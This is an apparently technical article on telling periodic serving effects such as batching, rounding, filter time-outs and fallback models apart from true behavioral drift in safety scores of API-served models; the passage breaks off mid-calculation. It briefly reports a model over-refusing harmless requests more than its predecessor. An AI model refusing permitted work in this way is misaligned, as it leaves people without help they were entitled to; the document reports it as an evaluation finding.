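# Separating Periodic Serving Effects from Behavioral Drift in Safety Evaluations of API-Served Models

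## What a safety score measures, and what can move it

Safety evaluations of language models measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, carries them out, or misleads the person asking. Developers, auditors, and companies that buy access to someone else's model all run them. Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, and outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An evaluator who repeats the same test through an API over weeks or months will see the score change. The model's behavior may have changed, but the difference may also come from the time of day, the systems around the model, or chance.

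In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to a model on Monday at 9 a.m., and it refuses 176 of them, or 88%. On Saturday at 11 p.m., the evaluator sends the same requests under the same version name, and the model refuses 166, or 83%. If the model had not changed and each score were a simple random draw, a gap of at least five points would occur about 15% of the time. Two scores are not enough to tell whether the drop came from chance, a dip that recurs every Saturday night, a slight daily decline in refusals, or a new filter that the provider installed on Thursday.

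### What a fixed name fixes

A snapshot is a named model version that the provider says will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one API alias, with two months between the tests. In long conversations, the second test showed the opposite balance between harmful and helpful behavior from the first. This is not very surprising with an alias, since the provider may have changed the model, but it would be hard to explain with a snapshot.

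How puzzling a change in a safety score is depends on what the provider has promised. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical across platforms and "do not change". The current wording in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is narrower. The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay fixed for a given name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and updates to them occasionally alter behavior. OpenAI's position is similar. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager there, as saying that the company would release a changed model under a new API name, except for one openly updatable name. But OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns that the numerical configuration of the infrastructure may change a few times a year. Customers can see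 such changes through a response field called the system fingerprint, which OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes.

The serving stack is everything between a request and the answer except the weights: hardware, software, routing, filters, and any hidden prompt the provider adds. An evaluator who calls an API always measures the snapshot and the stack together. Contracts don't keep either one fixed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the documents of five model providers and one hosting platform and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

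### From answers to a rate

Producing a safety score takes four operations. The evaluator sends a prompt, records the answer, passes the answer to a judge, and averages the judge's labels over all prompts. The judge is the program that labels each answer, and it is usually another language model; OpenAI used such graders for GPT-5. If the judge gives answer *i* the label $z_i = 1$ when it shows the behavior in question and $z_i = 0$ when it does not, the score over *n* answers is

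$$y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i .$$

The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the request, measured on a stated set of prompts. Readers need to know the prompts because a high rate is good on harmful ones and bad on harmless ones, where developers call it over-refusal. Refusals of both kinds can rise together. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a group of coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, and also over-refused more.

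The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. It need not equal 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with general safety advice, without refusing or complying. OpenAI's headline metric, "not_unsafe", is close to 100% minus the harmful-compliance rate. It counts answers that contain no content disallowed by OpenAI's policy. OpenAI built the prompts for this metric around cases that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a harmful-compliance rate of 2% on such a set does not mean that the model does harm in 2% of conversations.

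Honesty has no comparable standard measure. The honesty rate is the share of answers that meet a stated test of truthfulness or of not misleading the user, so its meaning depends mostly on the test. Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5, for instance, treats hallucination (presenting invented information as fact) separately from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A cycle or shift in one would be little evidence of a cycle or shift in the other.

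Each operation can go wrong without any change in the model. Judges sometimes mislabel answers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a manual review of 63 answers whose safety label had apparently flipped between serving conditions, of which only 17 were real changes in behavior. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as the model's answer, so one model name can have several scores. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that route some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included those substitute answers in its scores, while another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

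A safety score also depends on how much of the stack the test includes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its disallowed-content evaluations without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behavior. An outsider's score through the API can therefore differ from OpenAI's on the first day, without any drift. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the API without that prompt.

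### Five parts of a score

Suppose the evaluator now keeps going, and asks the same panel (the fixed set of prompts for every measurement) many times a week. The score at time *t* is then a sum of five parts:

$$y_t = \mu + c(t) + g(t) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau] + \varepsilon_t .$$

The level $\mu$ is the weekly average at the start of monitoring. On a chart it is a flat line.

The periodic component $c(t)$ repeats with a fixed period and averages to zero over a full week. Charts of $c(t)$ from different weeks would line up if laid on top of each other. It is safer to treat $c(t)$ as one pattern over the 168 hours of the week than to fit separate daily and weekly waves. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) argue in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* that the daily rhythm probably differs between weekdays and weekends, since usage does.

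The trend $g(t)$ starts at zero and changes slowly. It looks like a gentle slope, too shallow to see within any one day.

The step is an abrupt and lasting change of size $\delta$ at time $\tau$. (The symbol $\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau]$ equals 0 before $\tau$ and 1 from then on.) *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) documents an example. An update announced on August 7 cut the share of biology queries that triggered a switch to the weaker model by about 85%, while the model name stayed the same. A chart of refusals or substitute answers on biology prompts should have shown a sharp drop that week.

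Sampling noise $\varepsilon_t$ arises because the evaluator draws a finite number of random answers. It scatters the scores around the other four parts, independently from one point to the next. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent answers, its standard deviation is at most about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 2.5 percentage points for a refusal rate of 86% and 200 answers. With a fixed panel it is usually somewhat less, because a prompt that the model always refuses contributes no scatter. The noise is present even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who asked the same model version the same questions again and found that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

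The sum is a simplification. An incident that reduces refusals for one afternoon fits none of the five parts neatly and is best written as two steps, one down and one back up. The size of a cycle can also change, for example when a provider buys more hardware. The parts describe shapes in time, not causes, so a step may come from new weights, a new filter, or the judge. *MOSS* (2026) notes that a provider can change a hosted judge model without notice too.

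Sparse measurements make different shapes of change hard to tell apart. Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and ran the test on one OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. The models favored graduates of elite universities, and for this snapshot the standardized size of the advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Across all nine effects in the test, the pattern differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest test. Something probably changed, but two dates a year apart cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden. In a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, the advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves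 of a single run. Facchini reads this as instability of the model, though a chart with one point per month would have made it look like drift.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August. By August, one component of the model's measured bias had halved, a closely related component was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. The paper concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are pinned, and that a single summary score can miss the change.

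### Which number to estimate

When a score has a periodic component, a model's refusal rate depends on the hours over which it is measured. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model refuses 83% of harmful requests during eight busy hours each day and 87.5% during the other sixteen, with no trend or step change. Its refusal rate is 86% averaged over a full week, 87.5% at 3 a.m., and 83% in the worst hour.

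A rival model with a constant refusal rate of 85% is less safe than the first model on the weekly average, but safer in the worst hour. An evaluator who tests both at 3 a.m. will overstate the first model's lead, and one who tests the first at noon and the rival at midnight may rank them in the wrong order. Evaluators must also decide whether the average should weight every hour equally or by its number of requests. If 60% of requests arrive in the busy hours, weighting by requests gives the first model an average refusal rate of 84.8%, slightly below the rival's.

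Which value to report depends on how it will be used. The full-week average suits comparisons between models or between months, because it counts every weekday and every hour in the same proportion. The value at a given hour suits a company whose customers all write during office hours in one country. The worst hour matters most for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose when to ask. In the example, waiting for the busy hours raises the share of requests that the model does not refuse from 12.5% to 17%.

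The worst hour is also the hardest to estimate, because the minimum of a noisy series will show a bad hour in every model. If a model's true refusal rate is a constant 86% and it is measured with 200 answers in each of the week's 168 hours, noise alone will bring the lowest score down to near 79%. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the cycle first and take the low point from the fitted curve.

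Collecting more data doesn't help if the evaluator hasn't specified what quantity the score is meant to estimate. Tschisgale and Wulff, who found daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's physics scores, point out that most research assumes that repeated queries under fixed settings draw from one unchanging distribution. If that assumption is false, a large sample from a narrow window gives a precise estimate for that window only. A sample from a longer period averages over different distributions, and the result depends on which hours it includes.

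### Whether a serving effect counts as drift

Evaluators disagree about what to do with a cycle once they find one. A common approach treats serving effects as a nuisance, so the evaluator estimates the periodic component, subtracts it, and looks for drift in what remains. Kadadekar observes that evaluations usually treat the serving configuration as fixed background, and there is a decent argument for keeping it in the background. A developer who wants to know whether a model's safety training has worn off, or whether someone has swapped the weights, gains nothing from an alarm that a serving cycle sets off every Saturday night. Anthropic tells customers who see unexpected behavior on a stable model name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, and describes the resulting differences as minor.

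Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They decline to distinguish between sources of change, because any systematic difference can affect research and applications "regardless of its origin", and they think providers should disclose it. They queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Kadadekar, writing about how servers group requests into batches, likewise endorses the thesis that "deployment configuration belongs inside the safety envelope". A lower refusal rate at peak hours is then a safety finding in its own right, because users receive dangerous instructions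 whether the cause is the model's weights or the load on the server.

This second position seems right about what matters, but the parts still need to be separated, because a monitor meant to count all changes can miss cycles. Chauvin and colleagues' detector compares the average of 24 hourly samples with the average of the adjacent 24, so a dip that recurs at the same hour every day affects both averages equally and cancels out. They mention that providers might use lighter models during peak traffic, and their detector would largely miss a switch like that if it happened on a regular daily schedule.

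A count of changed answers is also hard to interpret on its own. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines behavioral drift between two versions of a system as the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome, such as a refusal in place of an answer. It notes that a value above zero is not itself a failure, since the change may be an improvement. If answers vary randomly, the value will be above zero even when the system has not changed. For example, if a model refuses a given prompt 90% of the time, the outcomes will differ in 18% of pairs of repeated runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The statistic therefore means little without a baseline from the unchanged system.

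A useful convention is to reserve "drift" for a trend or step in the served system's behavior, whatever its cause, and to report the periodic component separately, with its size and low point. The evaluator subtracts the periodic component when calculating drift but still publishes it. For the invented model above, the evaluator would report a refusal rate of 86% averaged over the week and 83% in the eight busy hours, with no trend or step larger than the smallest change the sampling could detect. A developer worried about the weights can use the drift result, and a company whose customers write at noon can use the busy-hour rate.

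## How server load could change a model's answers

A model can refuse less in busy hours, as the hypothetical one above does, only if other people's traffic affects its answers. Researchers have traced one way this can happen. Demand follows the working day and influences how many requests a server processes together in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and one changed word can turn a refusal into an answer. Experiments support each step, but the different word seldom changes whether the model refuses. Cruder mechanisms, such as switching to a smaller model at peak times, could change a safety score much more, though there is little evidence that API providers use them.

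### From the working day to the batch

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin et al., 2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests that a platform hosting thousands of models received between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening UTC, especially on weekdays, and lower overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted all year, while daily volume rose until late summer and autumn, then declined. If a model's answers depend on load, they could therefore show a slow trend as well as a cycle, even if the model had not changed.

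API traffic is not always so regular. For *BurstGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 10.31 million requests sent over 213 days by a little over 3,000 users of one regional provider of OpenAI's models. Chat requests followed working hours and weekdays. API requests, more than 90% of the total, came in irregular bursts with no daily or weekly rhythm, and Wang and colleagues suspect that programs sent them. Scale probably explains the difference. A few automated jobs can dominate the traffic of 3,000 users, but Nixon and colleagues' platform, where API traffic did vary with the time of day, had 314,970.

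Demand affects the model's arithmetic through the batch, the group of requests that a server processes in one pass. Batching saves time because the chip reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. More demand tends to mean larger batches, but each server's batches may hardly grow if the provider starts more servers to meet it.

### From the batch to a different word

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

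$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 .$$

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with the huge number. A language model computes a great many such sums for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a model's answers vary because the batch, the group of requests processed together, varies in size. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that usually runs these models, can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits single sums among several cores and combines the partial results. The additions then happen in a different order and round differently. The paper argues against an earlier common explanation, that the GPU's many cores finish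 their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results. Given the same batch, the server would give the same answer again, but a user can't see or control which other requests are in the batch.

The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which keep the order of addition the same at any batch size. With these, all 1,000 responses were identical.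 However, in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved invariant kernels and 26 seconds with the default software, so a provider that wants cheap, fast answers has a reason to keep the default.

The evaluator's own schedule can matter too. Servers often keep intermediate results for a prompt they have just processed, and some software adds up stored and fresh results separately, which again changes the order of addition. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their prompt, and that much of the reuse happened within short intervals. So the arithmetic may differ slightly depending on whether an evaluator repeats a prompt within a minute or later that day.

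Rounding changes a word only when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a tie in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of almost six points in the first answer may have been a single rounding step. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.133, which is $e^{0.125}$, and neighboring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32 are 0.125 apart, so the model's raw scores for the two words were one step apart if they lay in that range.

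Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers), the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics competition and 1.04 points on a 500-problem test. With only 30 problems, a few changed answers move the score a lot. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation on both tests.

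### From a word to a refusal

A changed word matters most to a safety score when it comes at the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their untrained versions and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens. Refusals often open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and even a model without safety training will probably continue safely if its answer is made to begin with one. If "I" and "Sure" are nearly tied as the first token, rounding could determine whether the model refuses or gives instructions.

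Such ties should be rare, because models strongly favor refusal on most plainly harmful requests. In the Feynman test, the answers did not split until the 103rd token, and by then whether the model refuses would normally be settled. Reasoning models may be more exposed, since they can write thousands of tokens before the answer begins. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. Even the first word of the final answer then follows a different chain of thought. The start of the reasoning may matter as well. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked an internal refusal signal in reasoning models and found that, on harmful prompts, it split clearly around the first generated token, and that this split was associated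 with unsafe behavior. On harmless prompts, the signal also dropped at that point in one model but stayed fairly stable in another, so a drop alone does not identify an unsafe answer.

### The batch-conditioned refusal study

In May 2026, Kadadekar published the most direct test of whether batching changes refusals. The study has four parts, all run at temperature 0 so that random sampling could not cause differences in the answers.

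The first part compared answers from three small models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. It covered 31,410 scored rows, each a prompt under a particular serving condition. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels, on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, in 0.14%. Scoring errors may account for much of this gap, which had suggested that refusals were unusually fragile. Manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent flips. Most of the others were automatic scoring errors, for example when a model refused in different words. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate. Kadadekar also counted a truthfulness test as a capability control, so the safety figures don't measure honesty.

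The second part extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile (p = 0.942). The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all under batching, with a correlation of 0.909. An evaluator could use this to screen models without a judge, since it only requires comparing two texts. Across all models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

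The third part kept the batch size at eight and varied which other requests were in the batch. Across 14,250 records, Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. This is weak reassurance for safety work, since a harmful-compliance rate could triple from 2% to 6% without being reliably detected. Of the 31 flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar confirmed from logs that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would tend to hide a real effect.

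In the fourth part, Kadadekar looked for the cause by taking 55 cases whose scores had already changed and rerunning them on one server with an H100 GPU. With the standard software, 22 of the 55 labels flipped, but with batch-invariant kernels, no labels flipped and the text didn't change at all. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused these particular flips. The 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often refusals flip, because Kadadekar picked the cases for their instability.

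The study has serious limits as a guide to commercial APIs. Three of its four parts used small models, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to very large models, clusters of many GPUs, or answers sampled at a higher temperature. One person reviewed the 63 cases, and nobody checked the judgments. The 15-model extension relied on automatic pattern matching, the kind of scoring that had exaggerated the first result. It is also unclear how well batch sizes of 1 to 32 represent quiet and busy hours at a large provider. A request to a popular model may never be processed alone, even at 4 a.m., and the splitting of sums happens mainly in small batches.

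### Why flips in both directions partly cancel

A flip rate counts changes in either direction, while a refusal rate registers only the difference between them. Let $f_R$ be the share of prompts that flip to refusal when the server gets busy, and $f_C$ the share that flip to compliance. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = f_R + f_C, \qquad \text{change in refusal rate} = f_R - f_C .$$

In the 15-model extension, 159 labels flipped to refusal and 81 to compliance. The net change was 78 out of 240 flips, so the average refusal rate moved by only about a third of the flip rate. On a panel of 1,000 prompts, about 24 labels would flip for a model as fragile as the worst of the 15. If they divided in the same proportion, 16 would become refusals and 8 would become compliance, and the refusal rate would rise by 0.8 points. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the typical net change would be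 about $\sqrt{24}$, or five prompts (0.5 points). Both changes are smaller than the sampling noise for a refusal rate of 86% on 1,000 answers, which is 1.1 points.

At the corrected rate of 0.16%, the answers to fewer than two prompts in 1,000 would change. Even if they all changed in the same direction, an evaluator collecting independent random answers would need about 375,000 from busy hours and as many from quiet hours before the difference reached twice its standard error. At higher temperatures, an evaluator usually can't observe a clear flip, because rounding only slightly raises or lowers the probability of a refusal.

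Batching can still produce a true cycle. If a server ran the same batch sizes every afternoon, the same few prompts on a fixed panel would tend to flip every afternoon. But flips in opposite directions largely cancel, so the cycle in the average would probably be a fraction of a point. A daily swing of several points in a refusal rate would most likely have a different cause. A flip that gives someone dangerous instructions is harmful even if another prompt flips to refusal, so Kadadekar recommends reporting rare flips and their direction separately from the average.

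### Different hardware

A provider may serve one snapshot on several kinds of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* notes that batch-invariant kernels stop the variation within one type of GPU but still give different results on another, and proposes a method called ReproFuse that makes the results identical on both. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that driver versions and library updates also change low-level arithmetic.

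OpenAI employees have acknowledged that small differences can arise from the batch and the hardware. A permanent move to new chips or software, like the occasional configuration changes that OpenAI's documentation warns of, would appear as a step in the measurements. A daily cycle would appear if a provider ran its usual traffic on one type of chip and added another type each afternoon to handle peak traffic. This is plausible, but no provider has publicly described doing it with a pinned model. If the chips differ only in rounding, the effect on a refusal rate should again be small.

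### Lower-precision copies

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and runs faster. This changes the weights themselves, and Kadadekar reports that companion studies on the same system found much larger effects from quantization than from batching. As a possible explanation for GPT-4o's cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a provider under heavy load might send requests to a quantized copy, trim the prompt, or sample from a reduced vocabulary. This would create a cycle that follows demand. They present no evidence that OpenAI did so.

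OpenAI employees have said that the company's API serves the same weights all day and does not switch to quantized copies when load is high. Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice about faulty answers, that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand". These statements are about switching between copies and don't reveal what numerical precision a provider uses the rest of the time. An evaluator outside the company also can't easily check them. I would still give them some credence, because a secret daily switch would be hard to hide from a large engineering staff.

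The faults behind that notice would have appeared in a daily score as steps down and then back up, with no repeating cycle. One bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and its impact grew from August 29. Another affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5. Anthropic attributed both to causes unrelated to demand.

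The case for lower-precision copies is stronger among independent companies that host open-weight models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3.1 in the last quarter of 2025 and noted that hosts of the same model can differ in quantization and safety systems. They measured speed, price and compatibility, but not whether the answers were equally good or safe. If a host permanently switches to a lower-precision copy, the score shifts abruptly and stays at the new level.

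A cycle could also arise even if no host changes anything. Some customers use a router, a service that picks a host for each request. Li and colleagues estimate that routing raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with the developer's own API. A router that selects the fastest host may use one in the morning and another in the afternoon. An evaluator testing through that router would see the difference between the two hosts as a daily cycle in one model.

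### Fallback models

A provider could also answer with another model when the requested one is full. When Gemini 3 Pro is overloaded, Google's command-line tool, Gemini CLI, lets the user choose whether to keep trying or switch to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Gemini CLI's *Model routing*, some internal calls, such as those that complete or classify prompts, switch models without asking. Both kinds of switching are features of a tool on the user's side, so they are not evidence that the Gemini API itself substitutes models. OpenAI employees have said that the company's API does no such routing. Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to a weaker model, but because of their content, not server load.

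If overload recurred every afternoon, a fallback would produce a potentially large daily cycle. Suppose 10% of peak requests went to a model that refuses 70% of harmful prompts, while the main model refuses 86%. The peak refusal rate would fall by 10% of 16 points, or 1.6 points. That is ten times the shift that batching would cause if all of Kadadekar's corrected flips went in the same direction. A permanent change in the fallback rule would add a lasting step change to the refusal rate.

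### Shorter reasoning budgets

Reasoning models use more compute the longer they think, so a provider could save capacity by lowering the reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before it answers. OpenAI has shortened the default thinking time in ChatGPT, and an employee said the aim was to reduce waiting, not cost. That change to the chat product took effect on a particular date, so it would appear as a step in test results. API customers can usually set the effort level themselves, but a provider could still change how much thinking a given level allows.

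There is no public evidence that any provider shortens reasoning for API requests at busy hours. If one did, the model's answers would change in a cycle, but it is hard to predict whether they would be more or less safe at busy hours, since extra reasoning could help a model recognize a harmful request or lead it to justify answering one. The length of a single answer is poor evidence that the reasoning budget has changed. On the mathematics competition, Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the hardware and batch size made the length of one reasoning model's answers vary with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. An evaluator who suspects a cut has to compare average lengths over many answers.

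### Safety filters that time out

The clearest documented link between load and safety involves the separate filter that many providers run over prompts and answers, rather than the model itself. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter on Azure OpenAI is down or cannot finish in time, the request still goes through without filtering. The response then carries an error message in the field that normally holds the filter's results.

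Suppose a model on its own complies with 6% of a set of harmful requests, and the filter cuts this to 2%. If the filter timed out on a quarter of requests at peak times, the harmful-compliance rate in those hours would rise to 3%. The rate would rise and fall in a daily cycle if the overload recurred each day, whereas an outage would raise it abruptly until service recovered, when it would drop back. Microsoft does not say how often time-outs occur or whether they cluster at busy hours. An evaluator can count them if the test program saves the whole response and not just the text. The program also has to handle blocked prompts consistently, because Azure returns them as errors, and a script that discards errors would leave the filter's successes out of the score.

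### A date or time in the prompt

The current date can affect a model's answers even when the server is idle. Chat products often include the date in a hidden prompt, as Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude apps do. Whether an API does the same varies by provider and model. A rough test is to ask the model for today's date in an otherwise empty conversation with no tools. If it answers correctly day after day, it almost certainly has access to the date.

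The effect depends on what the provider inserts into the prompt. The hour could produce a daily cycle, and the weekday could produce a weekly one. A date alone never repeats, so it would add a small shift that is new each day and shared by every answer given that day. Averaging over more days would reduce that shift, but collecting more answers on the same day would not. If a provider began inserting the date into a prompt that had not contained it, the score could also jump to a new level. None of these effects depends on traffic, so a cycle that stays the same through a public holiday, when demand is low, would suggest that the inserted time or weekday is the cause, rather than server load.

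## How strong is the evidence for daily and weekly cycles?

Almost all the direct evidence that a model's scores follow daily or weekly cycles comes from one study, in which GPT-4o answered the same physics problem repeatedly for three months. Tschisgale and Wulff, who ran the study, attribute about a fifth of the variation in the scores to daily and weekly rhythms, but their published figures are close to what sampling noise alone would produce. A few other researchers have compared chatbots' accuracy across days or hours and found no clear differences, though most of their tests could not have detected a daily cycle. No published study appears to have tested refusal, honesty or harmful compliance for such cycles.

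### Three months of one physics problem

From early August to October 31, 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff sent the same multiple-choice problem to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 every three hours and collected ten answers each time. They scored each answer from 0 to 1. The schedule had 702 time slots and yielded 6,930 answers. They filled the only gap in the data with the overall average.

The average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260 for single answers and 0.0829 for averages of ten answers. A straight line fitted to the series changed by about 0.015 over the whole period, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.303), so the study gives no evidence of a trend.

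Scores tended to be lower on Sundays and Mondays, and lower from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. Central European Summer Time than during the European day. The best slot of the week was Wednesday at 9 a.m. and the worst was Tuesday at 3 a.m. These extremes are weak evidence by themselves, because the week has 56 three-hour slots and each average comes from 12 or 13 readings. Even with no cycle, the best and worst averages would typically differ by about 0.11.

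### How a power spectrum finds a cycle

Tschisgale and Wulff therefore looked for cycles with a power spectrum, which shows how much a series varies at each frequency. For a frequency *f*, the power is proportional to

$$\left|\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\right|^2 .$$

The sum is large if the scores rise and fall in step with a wave of frequency *f*. If the high and low scores land at random points on the wave, they mostly cancel and the sum is small. With eight readings a day, the shortest cycle this method can identify is six hours.

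Random noise contains some power at every frequency, and a spectrum computed once from a noisy series is very jagged. Welch's method smooths it by cutting the series into overlapping segments, computing a spectrum for each, and averaging the results. Tschisgale and Wulff used segments of 175 readings, almost 22 days each, with each overlapping the next by half. This gives six or seven segments, depending on rounding. They also applied a Hann window, which fades each segment out toward its ends so that the abrupt cuts do not create false frequencies. The resulting spectrum is coarser, with 88 frequencies 0.046 cycles per day apart, and the window spreads a pure wave over several neighboring frequencies.

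They used a permutation threshold to decide which peaks were too high to be noise. They shuffled the 702 readings into random order 1,000 times, which keeps the scores but destroys any rhythm, and recomputed the spectrum each time. A peak counted as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled values at its frequency.

Six peaks passed, at periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff divided the total power of the six by the variance of the series and got 20.3%. The sum of the six waves ranged over 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest, about 14 points on a 100-point scale.

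### Why a daily cycle might appear at 21 and 28 hours

There was no peak at 24 hours, the obvious place for a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by supposing that the daily rhythm differs between days of the week. Let $f_d$ be one cycle per day and $f_w$ one cycle per week, and let the strength of the daily wave rise and fall by a fraction *m* over the week. Then

$$[1 + m\cos(2\pi f_w t)]\cos(2\pi f_d t) = \cos(2\pi f_d t) + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_d + f_w)t) + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_d - f_w)t).$$

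The result is a 24-hour wave plus two weaker ones, called sidebands, with frequencies of 8/7 and 6/7 of a cycle per day, or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The study found the predicted peak at 21 hours but not the one at 28 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the 30.9-hour peak might be the missing sideband, displaced by the coarse spacing of the measured frequencies and by power spreading between them.

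A steady 28-hour cycle is unlikely to explain the power at 30.9 hours. The spectrum has a frequency bin at 27.6 hours, much closer to 28, and with a Hann window, a 28-hour wave would put more than 200 times as much power there as at 30.9 hours.

The missing 24-hour peak is a bigger problem. As long as *m* is no more than 1, the 24-hour wave has at least four times the power of either sideband. It disappears only if the daily pattern reverses during the week, so that the good hours on some days are equally bad on others. A quiet weekend would only flatten the pattern. A 21-hour wave on its own is even stranger, because its peak comes three hours earlier each day and returns to its starting hour after a week. Tschisgale and Wulff correctly point out that users in many time zones could blur the daily rhythm, but this would weaken the sidebands too.

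### How much chance could explain

The following calculations are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures. At a 5% threshold, noise alone should produce about 4.4 "significant" peaks across the spectrum's 88 frequencies. The study found six. If the frequencies were independent, noise alone would produce six or more about 28% of the time. Neighboring frequencies are not quite independent, and the peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days are next to each other, so they may be one peak counted twice, as Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge.

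The variance is more telling. Averaging ten independent answers divides the variance of a single answer by ten, so sampling noise should give the averages a variance of

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10} = 0.00676,$$

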